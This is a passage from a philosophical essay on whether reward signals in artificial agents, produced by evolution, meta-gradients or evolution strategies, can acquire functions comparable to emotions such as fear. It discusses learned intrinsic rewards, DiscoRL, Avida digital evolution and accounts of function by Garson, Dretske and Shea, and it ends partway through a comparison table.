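The simulated bees have the signal most like dopamine. When a bee lands, one neuron's output equals the nectar found minus the nectar expected. Niv and colleagues compare this output with the activity of dopamine neurons, but warn that their model is very simplified. The bees have nothing like noradrenaline's effect on exploration. Some explore more than others because of the rule they inherited, and they can't become more exploratory when circumstances change. In the first three kinds of network, the signal affects action only indirectly, by changing connections that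 affect later behaviour. In the fourth, it affects responses immediately but produces no learning.

Most of these signals also lack valence (see the last column of the table), though dopamine seems to carry some. *Neurotransmitters as a Missing Dimension in Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), a position paper, describes experiments in which researchers stimulated dopamine-related neurons in rats while showing them a neutral cue. The rats began to approach the cue even though it came with no reward.

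A similar experiment would show whether the modulatory neurons in the T-maze agents have valence, since Soltoggio and colleagues didn't analyse how these neurons respond to reward. The experimenter would activate the neurons artificially whenever the agent reached one end of the maze. If the agent kept returning there, the signal would be working like a reward. If it only remembered more firmly whatever it had found, the signal would be strengthening learning without valence.

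Checking a signal's sign can't replace such a test, because whether the signal means "good" depends on how the rest of the agent uses it. In some of the moving agents that Giannakakis and colleagues evolved, the part of the network that evaluated food gave good food a negative value and poison a positive one. These agents ate just as well as the others, because the part that controlled movement had evolved to approach whatever had a negative value.

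A signal that only controls when a network learns is more like alertness than an emotion. It could accompany fear or delight equally well, since both are occasions for learning, so it doesn't serve the specific function of either. It also isn't an affective control state in Scheutz's sense, because it doesn't make the agent try to change anything in the world. Cosmides and Tooby's account is more favourable because it defines emotions by how they coordinate other mechanisms. A neuromodulator that reset learning, attention and action together would be a plausible way to do that, but none of these networks has one.

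Judged by the five conditions, the modulatory neurons of Soltoggio and colleagues have almost the opposite strengths and weaknesses to the prey's fear. The deletion test gives good evidence that selection kept the neurons because of their effect on learning, so that effect is their function on the etiological account. But regulating learning is not the role of any particular emotion. The prey's penalty for seeing predators fills part of fear's role, but it is uncertain whether selection spread the penalty for that reason.

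## Learned rewards without a population

An outer loop doesn't need a population if a computer can calculate how a small change to a reward function would alter the agent's later behavior. The computer can then adjust that one function directly, thousands of times. Researchers have used this method to learn reward functions and whole learning algorithms. Some of the results contain signals much like the prey's penalty for seeing a predator, but these signals did not descend from earlier generations. On the etiological account, they can have a function only if learning can give them one, as natural selection gave the heart its function.

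### A gradient through a lifetime

The *gradient* of a quantity is a list of numbers that measure how fast it rises as each parameter of a system increases. Most neural networks learn by moving every parameter a small step along a gradient. In the outer loop, a *meta-gradient* measures how an agent's success would change with the parameters that control its learning.

Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, applied meta-gradients to the optimal reward problem, which Singh and colleagues had solved by testing candidates one at a time. Let θ stand for the weights of the agent's policy π, and η for the weights of its reward function. After the agent takes action a in situation s, the inner update is

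new θ = θ + α G_η ∇θ log π(a | s)

Here α is the inner learning rate, and G_η is the discounted sum of learned rewards that follow the action in the same episode, meaning one attempt at the task. The last factor is the direction in which θ must move to make the action more likely. Actions that lead to a lot of learned reward therefore become more common. The task's own reward, such as food, appears only in the outer update:

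new η = η + β G_life ∇θ log π(a | s) ∇η θ

β is the outer learning rate, and G_life is the *lifetime return*, the discounted sum of task rewards over the agent's whole life, which can include hundreds of episodes. The new factor, ∇η θ, measures how different the agent's policy weights would now be if the reward weights had been slightly higher. The equation follows a chain of effects, in which the reward changes the policy, the policy changes the behaviour, and the behaviour changes how much food the agent gets.

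An example shows one outer step. An agent stands between two doors and has one policy weight, θ. It opens the right-hand door with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ), which is 0.5 when θ is 0. The reward function also has one weight, η = 0.2, the learned reward for opening the right-hand door. In this example, α is 1 and β is 0.1.

1. The agent opens the right-hand door and receives 0.2. The direction factor is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so θ rises to 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the probability of going right rises to 0.525.
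2. The program records that θ is now 0.5 times η, which makes ∇η θ equal to 0.5.
3. The agent opens the right-hand door again and finds food worth 1. The direction factor is now 1 − 0.525 = 0.475.
4. The outer update adds 0.1 × 1 × 0.475 × 0.5, or about 0.024, to η, which becomes 0.224.

If the agent had lost 1 behind the door, η would have fallen to 0.176. In the next lifetime, a new agent begins with random policy weights but keeps the adjusted reward.

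The reward function that Zheng and colleagues learned was a recurrent neural network, which has a memory. An agent's life could include thousands of policy updates, and tracing the reward function's effects through all of them would take too much computation. The program instead traced them through a limited number of updates, and a second network predicted how much task reward the agent would get in the rest of its life.

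### What the learned reward contained

The reward network in these experiments takes in everything that has happened in the agent's life so far, while the agent carries no memory of the objects' values from one episode to the next. Zheng and colleagues tested the network on four grid-world tasks.

In *Empty Rooms*, an invisible goal stays in one place for a life of 200 episodes but moves between lives. Until agents found the goal, the learned reward drew them towards places they hadn't visited. After that, it rewarded them for going back to the goal. Two standard hand-written curiosity rewards also made agents explore, but they kept distracting agents that had already found the goal.

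*Random ABC* has three objects, whose values change from life to life. A is worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. A sensible agent tries A and C once each, sticks with the better one, and never touches B. Agents with the learned reward nearly followed this strategy. The reward for approaching B was negative throughout, so a new agent didn't need many visits to learn that B was bad. This penalty resembles the prey's inherited dislike of predators.

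In *Key-Box*, the three objects are in boxes, which the agent can open only after collecting a key that earns no task reward. Agents that learned from the task reward alone never opened a box. New agents trained with the learned reward learned to fetch the key first, although the layout changed in every episode and the task had more than 3 billion possible states.

In the last task, the values of A and C swapped every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the learned reward for the agent's current favourite turned negative. The agent's choices became less fixed, and it adapted quickly when the swap came. An observer might call this restlessness, though Zheng and colleagues describe it as a motivation not to commit too firmly.

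The method did much worse when the reward network took in only the current step, because the network couldn't register which places or objects the agent had already tried. Judging rewards by the return from one episode instead of a lifetime also hurt performance in three of the four tasks. Trying A often means a loss in that episode, and the benefit comes later.

The learned reward also worked for agents unlike those it had developed with. It trained agents whose left/right and up/down moves were reversed, agents with four additional diagonal moves, and agents that used Q-learning instead of the original algorithm. Like the inherited rewards of Damoulas and colleagues, the learned reward records what is good but not how to get it. RL², a rival method that carries over a whole trained policy, did better when nothing changed, because its agents already knew how to get around, but it did poorly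 when the moves were reversed.

An outer gradient can also correct for a designer's bad hint. In *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023), the agent's reward can combine a learned function, the task reward and the designer's hint, each with an adjustable weight. The outer loop evaluates the combination only by the task reward that the resulting agent earns. If the hint misleads agents, the outer loop can lower its weight to zero.

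### Learned rules for learning

Even with a learned reward, the agents of Zheng and colleagues used a learning algorithm that people had written. Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, let the outer loop change the algorithm as well. Their agents had a policy and also produced a list of 30 numbers, y, to which the designers gave no meaning. A separate network, the Learned Policy Gradient, received the agent's recent rewards and outputs and returned two targets:

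change in θ ∝ π̂ ∇θ log π(a | s) − α_y ∇θ D(y, ŷ)

The target π̂ sets how much to strengthen or weaken the chosen action, and ŷ is the target for the 30 numbers in y. D measures the distance between y and ŷ, and α_y sets how strongly the agent reduces that distance. In a standard algorithm, π̂ would come from comparing what happened with the value function's prediction. Here the outer loop had to find both a substitute for the value function and a way to use it.

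The rule did so in small grid worlds and in chains of choices with delayed rewards. Oh and colleagues trained a small network to predict the true value of each position from the 30 numbers. Its predictions were almost as accurate as those of a standard value-learning method at the discount factor used in training, and more accurate at shorter horizons. When two agents started with different random numbers for the same situation, the rule made their numbers nearly the same. A variant of the rule that received a ready-made value function did worse.

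As with the evolved signals of Sequeira and colleagues, the designers had supplied the components. The rule's inputs included the reward, the discount factor, and the agent's outputs for the current and next situations, which are the main parts of Q-learning's update. The rule generalised only partly. Agents trained with it surpassed human scores on 14 Atari games that had not been used to train the rule, but overall it performed worse than A2C, a standard algorithm.

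Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind published a much larger version of this idea, DiscoRL, in *Nature*. They trained many agents in parallel, each in its own environment, while a single shared network set the targets for all of them. An outer loop estimated how well the agents did after learning and adjusted the shared network. The first learning rule they produced, Disco57, came from 57 Atari games, and they tested it on two sets of games it had not been trained on. They then added those sets to the training to produce Disco103, and tested both rules on three more games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They report that the rules matched or beat the best existing algorithms on several difficult benchmarks, and that rules discovered in more numerous and varied environments worked better.

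This system included value prediction by design. Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, describe the shared network as producing targets for actions, value predictions and further internal states. The DeepMind team examined the predictions that had no set meaning and found that some predicted large rewards moderately far ahead, while others predicted how undecided the agent's choices would be. A signal that rises before a large reward does a small part of what anticipation does in an animal.

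DiscoRL's success depends on scale and on the setting. Gaspard (2026) notes in *GREMLIN* that discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 specialised processor cores. In his own tests, with small agents and short training, DQN, a neural-network form of Q-learning, beat Disco103 on four of six human-designed tasks. Those conditions were very different from the ones in which the rule developed. Luo and Li found that Disco103 agents did better than agents with a standard algorithm when playing with unfamiliar partners, though nobody had trained for this. In the cooking game Overcooked, where two players must coordinate, Disco103 agents scored 9.96 with unfamiliar partners. Agents with the standard algorithm scored 18.49 with the partner they had trained with, but only 2.99 with unfamiliar ones.

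The DeepMind team's parallel agents all learn by the same rule at any given moment, so no version of the rule competes with another, although the team calls the agents a population. The agents sample different environments, and the program averages the resulting updates to the one shared network.

### Evolution strategies

An *evolution strategy* needs no gradient equations. It makes N copies of a system's parameters, adds random noise to each copy, scores the copies, and then moves the original parameters according to the scores. In the version that Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used to train language models, the update is

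new θ = θ + (α / N) × (Z₁ε₁ + Z₂ε₂ + … + Z_N ε_N)

θ now stands for whatever parameters the method is adjusting. Each ε is the noise added to one copy, after scaling by a number σ that keeps the copies close to the original. Each Z is that copy's score minus the average score, divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

For example, a system might have one weight, currently 1.0, with σ = 0.5 and α = 0.1. Noise of +1 and −1 gives two copies with weights of 1.5 and 0.5, which score 6 and 2. The average score is 4 and the standard deviation is 2, so Z is +1 for the better copy and −1 for the worse one. The update is (0.1 / 2) × (1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1)) = 0.1, and the weight becomes 1.1. Both copies contribute equally to the update, because the low score at 0.5 is a reason to raise the weight. The program then deletes both copies, neither of which had a weight of 1.1.

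The system can improve even if the original scored better than both copies. Suppose the original scored 7 at a weight of 1.0. If the score follows the parabola through these three points, the new weight of 1.1 scores 7.28.

Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, found this happening in real training. They used 30 noisy copies at each step to train a language model with 7 billion parameters on small Sudoku puzzles and arithmetic problems. Partway through training, the share of copies that beat the original fell to about zero, but the original kept improving. With less noise, copies did beat the original, but training was slower. Taking a small step toward the best of the 30 copies also improved the model, but averaging over all 30 improved it considerably more.

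Researchers have already used evolution strategies as an outer loop for learning. Evolved Policy Gradients, an earlier system cited by Oh and colleagues, used one to find an update rule for reinforcement learning, and *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022) used one to search for a learning algorithm. The recent use of evolution strategies on language models is new mainly in scale. Qiu and colleagues tested them on Countdown, a task in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. One model with 3 billion parameters improved from 10.0 to 60.5 per cent accuracy, while the best result from two common reinforcement learning methods was 32.5 per cent. For another model the gap was small, at 16.8 per cent against 14.5.

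Later work disputes the size of this advantage. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports results within 3 to 4 percentage points of GRPO, one of those two methods, and no clear win on Countdown. It also finds that the models lose earlier abilities. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) is more favourable, finding that models trained this way solve a wider range of problems over repeated attempts than models trained with GRPO. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, made the method efficient enough to use up to 1,048,576 copies at a time.

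Sarkar and colleagues treat an evolution strategy as gradient ascent on the average fitness of a cloud of variants around the current parameters. The strategy estimates the gradient by sampling the cloud, where a meta-gradient calculates it from the learner's equations. Selection in the prey simulation differs from both:

| | Meta-gradient | Evolution strategy | Selection with lineages |
|---|---|---|---|
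| Versions of the reward function at one time | one | one, plus temporary copies | as many as there are agents |
| Source of new variation | calculation | random noise | random mutation |
| What happens to a bad version | the program never builds it | it pushes the update the other way, then disappears | it leaves few descendants or none |
| What the next step starts from | the adjusted version | the old version plus a weighted average of the noise | descendants of the versions that did well |

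### Can learning give a signal a function?

The penalty for approaching B in Random ABC would keep new agents away from something reliably bad for them. If selection had produced the penalty, there would be a good case that this was its function. The strict argument against trained-only systems implies that the penalty has no function, because premise C limits selection to things that reproduce. Several philosophers have proposed theories of function that would relax this restriction.

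Garson's generalised account of function requires selection but not reproduction. In *What Biological Functions Are and Why They Matter* (2019), he argues that a trait's function is an activity that led to its differential reproduction or differential retention within a population. One of his main examples is the connections between neurons. When these compete for a place on the same cell, one that survives because of its effect gains a function, although it leaves no offspring. The population requirement is meant to exclude trivial cases. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but one rock's survival makes no difference to another's, so being hard is not a rock's function.

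The B penalty fails Garson's test if a meta-gradient produced it. There was only ever one reward network, so no rival network that rewarded agents for approaching B lost out to it. The program used the existing network to calculate which way to change it. The best case for an exception is the system of Gupta and colleagues, where the reward has several parts and the outer loop can reduce one part's weight to zero while keeping the others. If one part stayed because of what it did, and another's weight fell to zero, this looks a little like competing connections. But the parts don't replace one another. All of them could keep large weights if all were useful, and a part with zero weight is still in the formula.

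An evolution strategy does produce variants that differ in their scores, so it comes closer, but it still fails because the program retains none of them. Each copy contributes to the next version in proportion to its score, but this does not make the copies parents, because the worst ones would then pass on the opposite of their own traits. In the runs of Dailey and colleagues, the copies were also all worse than the individual they replaced. The oldest evolution strategy, from the 1960s, did retain variants in Garson's sense, since it compared one parent with one offspring and kept the better of the two.

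The number of parameters also matters. Dailey and colleagues show that, in a simplified model, the random part of an evolution strategy's step is √((d − 1)/N) times as long as the useful part, where d is the number of parameters and N is the number of copies. With 7 billion parameters and 30 copies, the random part is about 15,000 times as long. Nearly all the change in any single weight is then due to chance, much like drift in the fourth of the five conditions, so it would be a mistake to ask what that weight is for. For a reward function with ten weights and the same number of copies, the random part is only about half as long as the useful part.

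A meta-gradient separates useful weights from useless ones better than selection does. It credits each weight with its own estimated effect on the return, so a useless weight gains little from appearing alongside a useful one, whereas in the prey simulation the two could spread together. The B penalty clearly exists because of what it does, yet it has no history of selection.

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske argues that an internal state can acquire a function through learning, without rivals or offspring. He starts with an animal that has an internal state which occurs when a certain thing is present. If learning connects that state to the animal's movements because of what the state indicates, the state acquires the function of indicating that thing. The reward network's response to B fits this account fairly well, since the outer loop gave that response control over the reward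 because going to B was followed by losses. It fits less well if the outer loop also had to build the response, because Dretske's account begins with an existing indicator that then acquires a use.

Nicholas Shea's account, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), is the most accommodating. He asks whether a system produces an outcome robustly, in varied circumstances, and whether some process stabilised that outcome because of its consequences. Natural selection can stabilise an outcome, and so can learning from feedback or the outcome's contribution to the system's own survival. Feedback from the lifetime return stabilised the B penalty. The penalty would also count as robust if it steered agents whose moves were reversed and agents with a different learning algorithm, as the learned reward for Random ABC did as a whole. A reward function produced by an evolution strategy would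 pass the same test if judged as a whole.

Dretske and Shea both reject premise B, that only selection gives a state a function. Without that premise, the argument against trained-only systems fails even for the household robot, whose learned aversion to the top step would have the function of keeping it off the stairs. A defender of premise B can reply that both philosophers were mainly explaining how an internal state can represent or misrepresent something, and that it doesn't follow that learning can make a state an emotion. But premise A requires only that the state have the right function, so a defender who accepts that learning can give a state a function would need another reason to exclude the robot.

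### Gradient descent and natural selection

A different reply is that learning by gradient already is a kind of selection, because the mathematics is the same. In 1970 George Price published an equation for how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next:

change in average trait = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + change during transmission

Here z is an individual's trait, w is its number of offspring, and w̄ is the average of w. The first term is selection. Cov, the covariance, is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The update of an evolution strategy has nearly the same form, because the weighted average of the noise equals

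Cov(score, ε) / standard deviation of the scores

In the example with two copies, the covariance and the standard deviation are both 2, so their ratio is 1, and multiplying by α gives the step of 0.1. The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank extends the comparison in *The Price equation reveals a universal force–metric–bias law of algorithmic learning and natural selection* (2025). He uses Price's equation to write natural selection, gradient descent and several other learning methods in one form, which combines a force towards better performance with a rescaling, a bias and noise.

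Stephen Whitelam and colleagues had already proved a closer link in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2021). They considered a network whose weights undergo small random changes, each kept with a probability that depends on how it affects the network's error. When the changes are very small, the average path of many such networks is the path of gradient descent.

These results are strong evidence against one reason for treating learning as inferior, the idea that selection can reach designs that following a gradient never could. For small changes and a fixed measure of success, selection and gradient-following reach the same designs. But the results don't show that the two have the same kind of history. Compound interest and a growing colony of bacteria also follow the same equation, though only the bacteria reproduce. An evolution strategy replaces w, the number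 of actual offspring in Price's equation, with a score, and its copies have no offspring.

The result of Whitelam and colleagues also makes Garson's account look less natural. A network that keeps or rejects random changes plausibly satisfies the account, because it retains one variant at the expense of another, while a network that follows the gradient does not. Two reward functions could therefore change along the same average path and end with the same B penalty for the same reason, yet differ in whether the penalty has a function. Anyone who holds an etiological theory already accepts this for Yoshida's battery-powered agent and its evolved twin. It is harder to accept here, because both penalties also have a history of being useful and differ only in whether worse variants existed and were discarded.

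### Selection within one lifetime

If functions do require selection, that selection might still happen inside a single learner. Hamidi and Deacon (2025) argue in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* that theories of learning should take this possibility seriously. Their clearest example is the immune system, which makes many different antibodies partly at random and then selects those that recognise an invader. The body can therefore learn to fight substances that neither it nor its ancestors ever met.

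Some neuroscientists have proposed that brains do something similar. In one family of theories, patterns of neural activity copy themselves from one group of neurons to another with small errors, and the more successful patterns spread. Hamidi and Deacon describe a simulation in which networks pass on activity patterns according to how well each pattern solves a problem. They suggest that such a pattern could also represent a reward function, which could then vary, reproduce and undergo selection within one animal's life. They accept any mechanism with "replication with variation, along with competition and selection" of some of the replicating patterns.

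They also distinguish *instructional* learning, which follows a gradient towards a known objective, from *selectional* learning, which first generates candidates and then filters them through experience. Meta-gradients are instructional. An evolution strategy generates candidates as selectional learning does, but it uses them only to find a direction for the next update, and no candidate replicates. Neither method would meet Hamidi and Deacon's standard.

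Their argument is conceptual, and they acknowledge that neural Darwinism, an older theory of this kind, has won limited acceptance. That animal brains copy patterns in this way is still a hypothesis, but a programmer could build a machine that does. Its internal signals could satisfy premise C and acquire functions through selection during training. Premise D would then be false of a system that never belonged to an evolving population.

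Because no individual learns from its own death, such selection could give a pattern inside one learner the function of avoiding pain, falls or lost food, but not of avoiding death. This limit matters for fear, but it doesn't apply to the outer loops of Zheng and colleagues and of the prey simulation, because what they adjust outlasts the agents that die.

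## Is selection inside a computer real selection?

The comparison between meta-gradients and the prey simulation relied on the assumption that the prey undergo selection. But the prey are records that a program adds to a computer's memory and deletes, and a critic can say that this only imitates selection, as a weather program imitates rain. Premise C of the argument against trained-only systems requires real selection. If the critic is right, agents with evolved rewards are in the same position as the household robot.

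The argument that selection inside a computer is real rests on Premise C, which requires variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction but not cells or DNA. Programs in a computer's memory can meet all three requirements, so selection among them is real selection. In Discover (2005), Robert Pennock, a philosopher at Michigan State University, concluded that Avida, the system his group uses, "is not a simulation of evolution; it is an instance of it".

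### Programs that copy themselves

Avida runs a population of small programs that copy themselves. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used it to study how complicated abilities evolve. Each run began with 3,600 identical programs of 50 instructions. Fifteen of the instructions copied the program, one instruction at a time, and the other 35 did nothing. About one instruction in 400 was copied incorrectly, and occasionally a copy gained or lost an instruction. Each finished copy overwrote, and so killed, its parent or one of eight neighbouring programs.

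The programs compete for units of processor time. Each unit lets a program execute one instruction, so a program that receives twice as many units copies itself about twice as fast. A program gets more units by performing logical operations on strings of 32 binary digits. The hardest operation, EQU, gives a 1 wherever two strings agree and a 0 wherever they differ. For the short strings 1100 and 1010, the output is 1001. Performing EQU multiplies a program's processor time by 32, while the easiest operations double it.

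At the start, no program could perform any of the operations. After about 16,000 generations, 23 of 50 populations had evolved EQU. When the researchers rewarded EQU but not the simpler operations, none of 50 populations evolved it.

In the population they examined most closely, the first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions. Replacing any one of 35 of these with a blank destroyed the ability. Mutation had supplied 27 of the 35, and the rest came from the original ancestor. EQU lasted for the rest of the run because selection eliminated programs that could no longer perform it. The instructions are therefore there because of what they do, which meets the fourth of the five conditions.

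### A storm that wets nobody

The philosopher John Searle pointed out that nobody expects a simulated rainstorm to leave people drenched. He was arguing that a computer doesn't understand language merely because it runs the right program, but the point seems to apply to simulated selection too. In *Digital Evolution?*, Talbott (2008) is similarly sceptical of Avida and describes its inhabitants as "little bits of supposedly living, evolving computer code".

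For the prey simulation, the objection is right about some things and wrong about others:

| In the simulated world | In the computer |
|---|---|
| A prey animal eats | The program raises a number stored in that animal's record |
| A predator eats a prey animal | The program deletes the prey's record and raises a number in the predator's |
| A prey animal has a child | The program copies the parent's reward weights into a new record, with random changes |
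| Fear spreads | A growing share of the records contains a negative w |

Selection inside a computer is real because selection requires unequal copying, which the computer carries out. The food and eating are simulated, but the computer actually copies the weights and deletes the records, and the share of negative weights grows. A simulated storm isn't wet, because wetness requires water, but a chess game on a screen is a real game because chess requires legal moves, not wooden pieces.

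Some programs do only simulate selection. If a share p of a population carries a variant, and its carriers leave a fraction s more offspring than the others, the share in the next generation is

new share = p(1 + s) / (1 + ps)

With p = 0.1 and s = 0.5, the variant's share rises to about 0.14. A spreadsheet can calculate this for a thousand generations, but it stores only the share, and nothing in it reproduces. The prey simulation stores each animal separately and copies an animal's weights when that animal has a child.

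Pennock (2007) argues in *Models, simulations, instantiations, and evidence* that a simulation always captures some relevant property of its target and omits another, and that the purpose determines which properties are relevant. The same system can therefore be a simulation for one purpose and an instance for another. Avida is a simulation for someone studying how organisms evolve, because it omits their chemistry, but that omission doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction lead to adaptation. *Evolution of Digital Organisms*, a school lesson from TeachEngineering, describes Avida and its classroom version as "instances of evolution in a model environment", and this description also fits the prey.

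A more difficult question is what exactly undergoes selection. Olson (1997), in *The Ontological Basis of Strong Artificial Life*, raises a version of this question for those who say that computer organisms are alive. If the organism is a pattern of information, like a program in the abstract, it can't change, but living things do. If it is a physical thing, it must consist of pieces of metal and silicon inside the machine. Olson finds the physical answer strange but the most defensible.

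Olson's argument is about life, but selection doesn't require the members of a population to be alive. Genes undergo selection, and few people would call a gene a living thing. Still, his argument shows that a defender of digital selection should treat the members of the population as particular copies, each stored in some part of the memory at a certain time. Unlike an abstract program, a stored copy can leave descendants and be overwritten by another copy.

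### Who picks the winners

One could still object that the results reflect the experimenter's wishes, because in genetic programming the researcher writes the fitness score that determines which programs spread.

But people have been selectively breeding animals for thousands of years. A breeder who wants fast dogs decides which dogs have puppies. The dogs still vary in speed, pass on some of that variation, and leave more or fewer puppies because of it, which is all premise C requires. It would be odd to say that a greyhound's long legs have no history of selection just because a person did the selecting.

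An explicit score affects which function a trait acquires. Suppose an experimenter scores prey by how long they live, and a negative predator weight spreads because it keeps them away from predators. Its function is then to make prey avoid predators. Now suppose the experimenter scores prey by the weight itself, with lower weights scoring better. Negative weights will spread even in a world without predators. The weights vary, the prey inherit them, and some leave more copies than others, but nothing a weight makes an animal do contributes to its success, so the weight doesn't have the function of keeping animals away from anything.

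Scheutz has other reasons for preferring implicit fitness. An explicit score is usually fixed in advance, whereas the traits that help an agent reproduce change as the agents and their surroundings change. Someone who wants to learn whether affective states are useful also can't know beforehand which features to reward, and any choice would steer the result. He recommends making the ability to reproduce the only criterion. He accepts that a conventional evolutionary algorithm could produce fear-like states, but this wouldn't show that they would also evolve among agents that simply live, compete and have offspring.

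This is a good argument about what we can learn about nature from an experiment, but it doesn't show that explicit fitness produces something other than selection. Implicit fitness doesn't remove the experimenter's influence either, since Kanagawa and Doya still had to tune the prey's environment.

Avida falls between the two. Lenski and his colleagues set the rewards, but the reward is processor time, which is useful only to a program that can still copy itself. Of the 23 mutations that first produced EQU, 20 destroyed one of the parent's simpler abilities, and 13 made copying less efficient. The researchers chose the reward for EQU, but they did not choose the net effect of any of these mutations on fitness. Discover describes a later version in which the programs used up a limited supply of numbers, so the benefit of an operation also depended on how many other programs performed it. In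 that version, all 50 populations evolved EQU.

The experimenters' control is also limited in practice. Charles Ofria, who directed the laboratory, once tried to stop adaptation by testing every mutant and killing those with a beneficial mutation. According to Discover, the digital organisms still adapted.

An experimenter who writes the laws of a world has more power over it than a breeder has, but the conditions for selection don't depend on where the environment came from. Richard Lenski also keeps twelve populations of real bacteria on a meagre diet of glucose, which he chose because it puts them under strong selection. They are among the clearest demonstrations of natural selection that biologists have.

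### What the penalty is for

If selection has given the prey's penalty a function, one still has to say what that function is. The simulation contains no real predators, so the obvious answer, that the penalty keeps the animal away from predators, isn't literally true. One could say instead that it keeps the animal's record out of certain states of the computer's memory, or simply that its function is to get copied.

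Getting copied is the easiest to rule out as a trait's function. Every selected trait helped its bearers leave copies, so getting copied can't distinguish one trait's function from another's. Genes for a good heart also spread by getting copied, but the heart's function is pumping blood, because that is the effect that helped those genes spread.

Someone might defend the obvious answer by saying that the simulation creates a world of its own, in which the predators are real. Olson, discussing computer organisms, objects that if a programmer creates a world by describing it, then Tolkien created a planet with elves and goblins by writing *The Hobbit*. A simulation is much more detailed than a novel and has definite rules about what happens next, but Olson replies that adding detail to a description doesn't make it more likely to be true of anything.

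Each prey record in the computer's memory contains a position, and the program deletes the record when a predator's mouth, which is also stored as a position and shape, touches it. If negative weights spread because they made such contacts rarer, then rarer contacts are the most that selection could have favoured, because nothing else happened. The same code would have run and the same weights would have spread if Kanagawa and Doya had called the predators "bulldozers".

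An animal can lower s, the number that measures how close a visible predator is, by turning its back, and still get caught. The function therefore concerns the cause of the deletion, not just lowering s.

A similar puzzle arises with real animals. A frog snaps at small dark things that move, and philosophers disagree about whether the function of this response is to catch flies or to catch small dark moving things. Either answer describes a real event, but the simulated case has the further problem that one of the descriptions refers to something that doesn't exist.

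The word "predator" can still be accurate if it refers to a role. Ecologists might use it for anything that gains the means to reproduce by destroying others. The second species in the simulation does this, since a record that causes a deletion gains a number that makes further copies of it more likely. The penalty therefore has the function of avoiding predators in this sense, but not in the ordinary sense, which includes teeth, flesh and injury.

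Avida's programs avoid the problem because the things they act on don't stand for anything else. A program that performs EQU really does compare strings of binary digits, and processor time is a real resource in the computer, not a representation of food. This makes Avida the clearest case of selection for a definite function, though that function has nothing to do with emotion. The effect in the prey is more like what an emotion does, but part of the likeness comes from how people interpret the records.

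### Small populations and short runs

Even if selection inside a computer is real, there may be too little of it to matter. SimWorld runs began with only 20 agents, and Kanagawa and Doya's prey numbered a few hundred. Both populations evolved for only about 500 generations. When a run ends, the researchers may delete the population.

Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, examines the usual verbal recipes for selection and finds several kinds of case that they don't handle well. His later book suggests asking how close a population is to the clearest examples. It defines a Darwinian population, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes it, as one with "the capacity to undergo evolution by natural selection", and it allows for both paradigm and marginal cases. The philosopher Burian, reviewing the book in 2010, lists the features that put a population nearer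 to one end or the other. Three of them do most of the work:

- **Heredity:** how closely offspring resemble their parents.
- **Smoothness:** whether small changes in a trait usually make only small differences to fitness.
- **Dependence on the individual:** how far success depends on an individual's own traits, as opposed to where it happens to be.

The prey do well on heredity, and probably on smoothness, because most mutations to their weights are tiny. They do less well on the last feature, since a newborn's success depends heavily on how much food is nearby. In Avida, by contrast, a single mutation can have a large effect. In the population the researchers examined most closely, one mutation cut fitness by more than half, and the next one produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared.

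*Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) supports Godfrey-Smith's claim that members of a paradigm case must also compete to reproduce. In Avida, programs compete directly because each birth removes another program. The prey compete for food and space.

Godfrey-Smith also distinguishes reproducers by what does the copying. Burian explains that cells reproduce on their own, given raw materials, while genes are "scaffolded" because they need the machinery of the cell around them. An Avida program is like a cell in that it contains its own copying instructions, which a mutation can ruin, but it needs the Avida software to carry them out. A prey record is more like a gene, because it contains no copying instructions and a separate part of the simulation copies it. Since genes evolve by selection, the prey's dependence on the simulation doesn't rule out selection among them.

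A small population doesn't stop selection either, but it makes the results harder to interpret. A standard formula in population genetics gives the chance that one new variant takes over a well-mixed population of constant size N:

P = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

A variant with a 10 per cent advantage in offspring (s = 0.1) takes over about 18 per cent of the time, whether the population is 20 or 3,600. A variant with no advantage takes over with probability 1/N, where N is the population size, which is 5 per cent for 20 individuals and about 0.03 per cent for 3,600. So a variant that has taken over a population of 20 may well have been useless, but one that has taken over a population of 3,600 almost certainly was not, unless a great many useless variants had also arisen.

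Selection can occur in a short run, but the run's length limits what it can build. If a weight spreads over ten generations because it keeps its carriers alive, it has spread by selection. But evolution in the prey simulation only had to adjust a few numbers, while in Avida it combined more than two dozen mutations into one ability over thousands of generations.

Deleting a simulated population after a run also doesn't change the functions of its traits, because a function depends on the trait's past. Likewise, if Lenski's laboratory threw out its bacteria tomorrow, the explanation of why they had grown so quickly would stay the same.

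### Three routes to one reward function

Suppose three laboratories obtain the same reward weights for prey: 5 for eating, 5 for seeing other prey, 0 for movement and −10 for seeing a predator. In the first laboratory, the weights evolved in a world with births and deaths, where negative predator weights spread because they kept prey from getting caught. In the second, a program drew a thousand random sets of weights, raised a prey animal with each, and kept the set whose animal lived longest. In the third, a programmer who thought prey should dislike predators typed the numbers in.

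New prey with these weights will learn and behave in the same way in all three laboratories. Does the −10 have the function of keeping them away from predators, in the role sense of the word? The answer depends on which position one takes:

| Position | Births and deaths | Sorting routine | Typed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers only simulate selection | no | no | no |
| Selection counts only if nobody writes the score | yes | no | no |
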